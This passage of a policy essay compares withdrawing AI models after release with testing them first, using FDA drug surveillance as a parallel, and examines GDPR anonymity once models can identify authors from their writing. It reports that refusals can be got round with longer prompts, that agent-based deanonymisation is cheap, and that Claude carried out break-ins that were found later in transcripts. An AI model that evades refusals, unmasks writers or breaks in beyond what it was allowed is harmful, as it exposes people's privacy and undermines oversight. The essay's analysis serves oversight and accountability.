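The process took less than a week, which is about as well as learning from use can be expected to work. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, nobody had a reason to hide it, and OpenAI had a better version ready to restore. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many of them to the flattery, possibly including people in a mental-health crisis for whom constant agreement could be dangerous.

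Restoring an older version is less useful when the problem is a capability, because the older version may have it too. Withdrawing o3 would not have stopped people from working out where photographs were taken, since GPT-4o could often do the same. By late 2026, leading models from several companies could identify authors from their writing, so withdrawing any one company's model would not have made the ability unavailable. A developer can instead train the model to refuse or block certain requests, but a longer prompt may get around a refusal, as Piper found with her college essay.

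Customers may also resist the withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing a model they liked that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The replacement wasn't a safety measure, but a company that expects the same reaction may hesitate to withdraw a model over a danger its customers can't see.

Stopping a model before release avoids most of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra over its hacking ability. In September, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation shows that a company will sometimes give up a finished product, but it supports checking capabilities before release, because OpenAI acted before any customer had built on the model and while it still controlled every copy.

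#### Models that nobody can recall

A developer loses that control on the day it releases an open-weight model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him warning that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back".

Before OpenAI published the model that August, its staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this copy did not reach the High threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. This is the right kind of test for an open model because it covers some of what other people may later do to the model, but it covers only the dangers that OpenAI chose to train for.

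Discovering a danger in an open-weight model after release is still useful, because software makers can repair the flaws the model exploits and developers can keep the same ability out of their next release. But these measures take time and leave the model available, so anyone with a copy can use the dangerous ability in the meantime. If the danger is severe, even a quick discovery comes too late for the most effective remedy, which is removing the model.

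### How medicines compare

For decades, drug regulators have combined testing before release with monitoring afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects at least two adequate, well-controlled trials before it approves a new drug. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the agency has increasingly relied on evidence from after approval over the past decade, and it can order a company to carry out further studies.

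Trials miss rare side effects because they include too few people. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had the side effect. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* suggests this as one explanation for its finding that the longer these drugs had been on sale, the more safety problems had emerged.

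In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and public safety announcements. Seventy-one products, or 32%, had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

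That figure runs from the first patient harmed to the regulator's response, so it includes more than the time someone took to notice the problem. Of the 123 events, only three were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety announcements. In most cases doctors kept prescribing the drug, but knew more about its risks.

Downing and colleagues also found that later safety events were more than twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval. The FDA can grant this approval on less complete evidence when patients have a serious illness and few alternatives. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36 of them (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first.

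The 69% is not directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because most of the actions on the cancer drugs were ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Drugs for very serious illnesses may also be inherently more toxic. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if less testing before approval leaves more to discover afterwards.

American drug law also gives a manufacturer 15 days to report a side effect that is both serious and "unexpected", meaning that the drug's label does not already list it. Anyone can therefore check the label to see whether a harm is new. No AI law in the table works this way. A system card would be a poor substitute for a label because it may omit an ability that the developer already knows about, as o3's system card omitted the model's ability to work out where a photograph was taken.

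#### Where the comparison fails

A drug's chemistry stays the same while it is on sale, so evidence can accumulate for years. AI developers replace their models much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, and customers can change what any of these models does by adding tools. Among the affected drugs, the first serious problem typically took 4.2 years to emerge. If a model's first serious problem took that long, most people would have stopped using the model long before. AI problems may well emerge faster, because a model can gain millions of users in a week, but nobody has done a study like Downing's of AI models.

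Medicine also has an independent regulator, the FDA, which examines the trials and can refuse approval. None of the AI laws in the table requires a regulator's permission to release a model. Someone who cites the FDA in favour of learning from use is citing a system in which monitoring supplements compulsory testing.

Drugs mainly harm the people who take them, and those people usually have a doctor who can look for symptoms and report them. An AI model may harm someone who has never used it, such as the writer of an anonymous post, and that person may never learn that a model was involved.

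The most important difference is that news of a dangerous ability can make it more common, whereas news of a rare side effect usually makes it less common, because doctors stop giving the drug to the patients most at risk. If only one prompt in a million brings the ability out, ordinary users will hardly ever come across it, but once somebody posts that prompt, anyone can use it on every attempt. A drug company can publish a warning as soon as it is sure of the danger, but an AI developer may have to block the prompt first, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

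## Whether a record helps with a capability nobody recorded

Suppose the furniture shop from the earlier example opens a second chatbot, which visitors can use without logging in to ask general questions about sofas and mattresses. In its record of processing, the shop gives the purpose as answering customers' questions and notes that the chatbot holds no names. The shop keeps the messages indefinitely because it regards them as anonymous. A year later, the developer replaces the model behind the chatbot with one that can often infer who wrote a message. Nobody at the shop asks the model to do this.

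The entry is as accurate as before, but the shop may now have legal duties to the people who wrote those messages.

### An ability is not processing, but storage is

Under the GDPR, processing means an operation on personal data, such as collecting, storing or using them. The new model's unused ability to name someone is not an operation, so it does not count as processing. But the shop has been storing messages all along, and this storage fell outside the GDPR only because the messages were anonymous. If their writers are now identifiable, the shop is processing personal data just by keeping the archive.

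Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or somebody else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and technology. Calling a text anonymous is therefore a claim about what other people can do with it, and that claim can become false even if the text doesn't change.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, accepts this consequence in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the guidelines, anonymous data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the controller is then accountable for processing them. The shop's archive could therefore become personal data without anyone noticing. The Board recommends periodic reassessment as good practice, but it does not expect controllers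 who assessed their data under its predecessor's 2014 guidance to start again.

Leaving out names was never enough to prevent identification. The EDPB considers someone identified if they can be distinguished from other people in a given context, and so could be treated differently. In its example, several people on a street are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both. A retired lighthouse keeper who asks about delivering a mattress to a small island may be just as easy to pick out, even without AI. The shop's entry may therefore have been wrong from the start, in which case the new model only increases the number of people affected.

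### Anonymous to whom?

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Chiara (2025) calls this the "relative approach". The shop must therefore consider what it could do with the messages, and what anyone likely to obtain them, including a hacker, could do.

The shop can't simply reply that it has no interest in who its customers are. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. A lack of expertise is no defence either if the shop could easily hire an expert, and here it already pays for the model. The developer's terms may forbid the developer's customers from identifying people, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one.

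The shop has better arguments. Good security means fewer people could reach the archive, and tests of author identification found that models seldom recognise people who have published little. But unless the shop handles the identifiable messages separately, the archive as a whole is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected.

A method of identification also doesn't have to work every time to be effective. But the EDPB does not count a method as effective if an organisation correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of its many guesses is correct. Author identification is more worrying, because the models' confidence separated most of their right answers from their wrong ones. It probably meets the EDPB's standard, at least for well-known writers.

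These guidelines are a draft, open for consultation until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Lawmakers may also change the test. Stalla-Bourdillon reports in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026) that the Council of the European Union rejected the European Commission's reading of the *SRB* ruling. The Council's compromise text from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would have controllers consider their own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". That wording would help an organisation with no access to a good model more than it would help the shop.

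### Identifying people in published interviews

Anonymity in published research data can fail quickly. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The following month, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, reported using widely available AI tools to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works. The links revealed the works' authors and in some cases uniquely identified the interviewee. Li notified Anthropic.

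Another team then tried to identify 33 of the scientists. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports that the team's AI agent correctly named nine, named the wrong person for two, and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers. They had chosen scientists who talked about their past research, so the success rate of about a quarter does not apply to everyone Anthropic interviewed. The nine correctly named were 7% of all 125 scientists.

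*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 61 candidates whom it could name. Those are possible matches, not confirmed identifications.

The second team also tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The team first removed the details that directly identified them. The agent correctly named 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. People who publish such links are not trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than most anonymous users.

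The most important result for Recital 26 may be the agent's cost of $1 to $4 per person. Suppose a human investigator charges $50 an hour and needs four hours for each person. Investigating all 338 people would cost $67,600, compared with at most $1,352 for the agent. A court might well have considered $67,600 disproportionate for an archive of forum posts, but it would be harder to say that of $1,352. An entry that correctly described such an archive as anonymous a few years ago could therefore be wrong now.

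The shop's messages are safer than these interviews because they are much shorter and contain fewer clues, and because the shop has not published them. Anthropic can't recall the copies of its interviews that other people have downloaded.

### Who is responsible when somebody uses the ability

Asking the model to name a writer is clearly processing, and the controller is whoever decided why and how to do it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) deal with collecting training data, but their reasoning applies fairly well to prompts. An organisation's role depends on the facts, and it is responsible for the processing whose purposes and essential means it determines.

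| What happens | Probable controller | What the shop should do with its record |
|---|---|---|
| The shop keeps its old messages after the model changes | The shop, if the writers are now identifiable | Treat the messages as personal data and add a deletion deadline where possible |
| Marketing staff ask the model who wrote the complaints | The shop | Add the new purpose, and any new recipients |
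| An employee does this out of curiosity, against the shop's rules | The employee, for the misuse | Leave the purposes alone, but check whether there is a data breach to report |
| A visitor pastes in a stranger's post and asks who wrote it | The shop, at least for running the chatbot | Check whether the entry covers data about people who are not customers |
| The developer uses the shop's messages for its own research | The developer, for the research | Add the disclosure if the shop agreed to it; the developer needs its own entry |

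The visitor's case is the hardest. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities does not cover companies that provide the means for them (Recital 18). The shop chose to put a powerful model on its website, so it can't easily place all the responsibility on the visitor. But it never decided to identify strangers and may not know that its chatbot can. It could block such requests only after learning that the model can answer them.

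Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not identify people solely to comply with the regulation, so the shop does not have to identify who wrote its old messages. Without that rule, the shop might have to use the same ability that caused the problem.

The shop should therefore correct its record even if nobody has used the ability, provided the messages are now personal data and no exemption applies. The corrected entry would show an investigator that the shop holds personal data, but not why it once thought otherwise. The EDPB also expects controllers to keep documentation of how they anonymised data and tested the result. A dated note of which models the shop tried and what they failed to infer would be much more useful to the investigator than the entry.

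### Whether the model itself is anonymous

Personal data could come from the model as well as the messages, because the model may retain some from its training. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that models do not retain personal data. According to G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, the authority reasoned that the numbers inside a model do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people.

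The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain them, deliberately or not, by asking it questions. Authorities must judge each model separately and may demand less testing for an internal model than for one open to the public.

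Author identification is a problem for the second condition. When Claude named Kelsey Piper from her prose, it gave information about a real person, and it had almost certainly learned her style from her published work. This suggests that the model is not anonymous, although no authority or court seems to have ruled on the point. If that is right, an ability missing from every release document can change the model's legal status.

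The Board lists the documents that an authority should ideally find when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. They include:

- any impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary;
- advice from the data protection officer;
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, for each source of training data;
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results;
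- what the developer told the companies using the model about the remaining risks.

This documentation is far more informative than an Article 30 entry, and more depends on it. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. But the tests cover only known methods of attack, so passing them "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks", in the EDPB's words.

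The Opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model retains personal data and the same developer runs it, authorities must decide case by case whether the later use is lawful. If another company runs it, authorities should ask whether that company first made appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found an infringement. If the developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the unlawful training should not affect whether later use is lawful.

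A discovery made after release can therefore remove a developer's protection. Suppose a developer trains a model unlawfully, and everyone accepts in 2025 that the model is anonymous. In 2026, a user shows that it can name people whose writing was in the training data. The developer can no longer rely on the model's anonymity, and an authority could in some circumstances order the developer to delete it. If the furniture shop had chosen that model, it would want to show what it had checked beforehand, and a record made at the time would be good evidence.

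### Italy's case against OpenAI

The best-known European case of an audit after an incident began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. On 30 March, after reading about the leak in the press, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April, on conditions, and continued to investigate.

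In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a case that by then covered much more than the leak. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of not reporting the leak to it, poorly explaining how it used data, having no system to check users' ages, and not running a publicity campaign that the authority had ordered. It also accused the company of failing to prove that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before training began. A dated record could have done much to settle that last accusation.

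OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the court annulled it without considering whether the accusations were true. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that Italy should then have handed the case to Ireland, as other countries' authorities had done. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

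Three years after the leak, it was still not settled whether OpenAI had broken the law. An inquiry can last longer than the models it concerns, though the delay here came from a dispute about jurisdiction and does not show that records are useless. The only quick step was the emergency ban, which the Garante imposed before it had examined OpenAI's documents in any depth.

Authorities may also lack the means to follow up on what they find. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totaling €47,000. Authorities can resolve cases without fines, so these figures don't show how many breaches went uncorrected.

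### Inventories, logs and outsiders with access

An Article 30 record is an inventory that covers the questions people expected when they wrote it. Suppose the furniture shop later learns what its new model can do and wants to know whether anyone has used it to identify a writer. The shop can't find out from the inventory, but a log of each message and reply, with the time and model version, can help, even though nobody had this question in mind when setting it up. Anthropic could search for old break-ins by Claude only because it had kept the transcripts.

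Logs record only what people did with a model. If no visitor ever asked the shop's chatbot to name a writer, even a complete log would contain no sign of the ability. To discover it, somebody would need access to the model and the freedom to ask new questions.

In 2026, some AI companies began to give outsiders that kind of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. The month-long exercise concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions.

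Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes a more lasting arrangement. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic compares to that of examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

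Assessors with standing access can investigate a surprise without waiting for an incident or a court order. METR's request for Anthropic's files has already shown that asking can be useful. But these assessors concentrate on severe risks, and unlike banks, which can't choose their examiners, the companies chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them.

The furniture shop has no such assessors and depends on what the developer tells it. If an assessor found that the model could identify writers, the shop would need to hear about it before it could reconsider its archive.

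### What logs cost in privacy

A log detailed enough to answer unexpected questions is also a large collection of private conversations. The leak that began the Italian case exposed only conversation titles, and a leak of the full text would be far worse. If a company keeps logs to investigate author identification, somebody could use that capability on the logs themselves. Better models add to the danger, because they may be able to identify people who were anonymous when the company saved the logs.

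The longer the shop keeps messages, the more a hacker could steal, but the further back the shop can investigate. If it receives 2,000 messages a month and deletes them after six months, a hacker could steal at most 12,000. If it keeps them for three years, the figure is 72,000. But Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of Claude's break-ins, so a six-month limit would have destroyed the transcript before anyone looked for it.

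That transcript came from a test, not a customer's conversation, which suggests a reasonable compromise. Developers can keep logs of their own tests and internal work for years, since these contain relatively little about outsiders. A company could delete the text of customers' conversations early and keep only the time, the model version and a list of the tools the model used. Those records would still help an investigator trace a break-in, but they would not show whether anyone had asked the chatbot to identify a writer, because that request and its answer exist only in the text.
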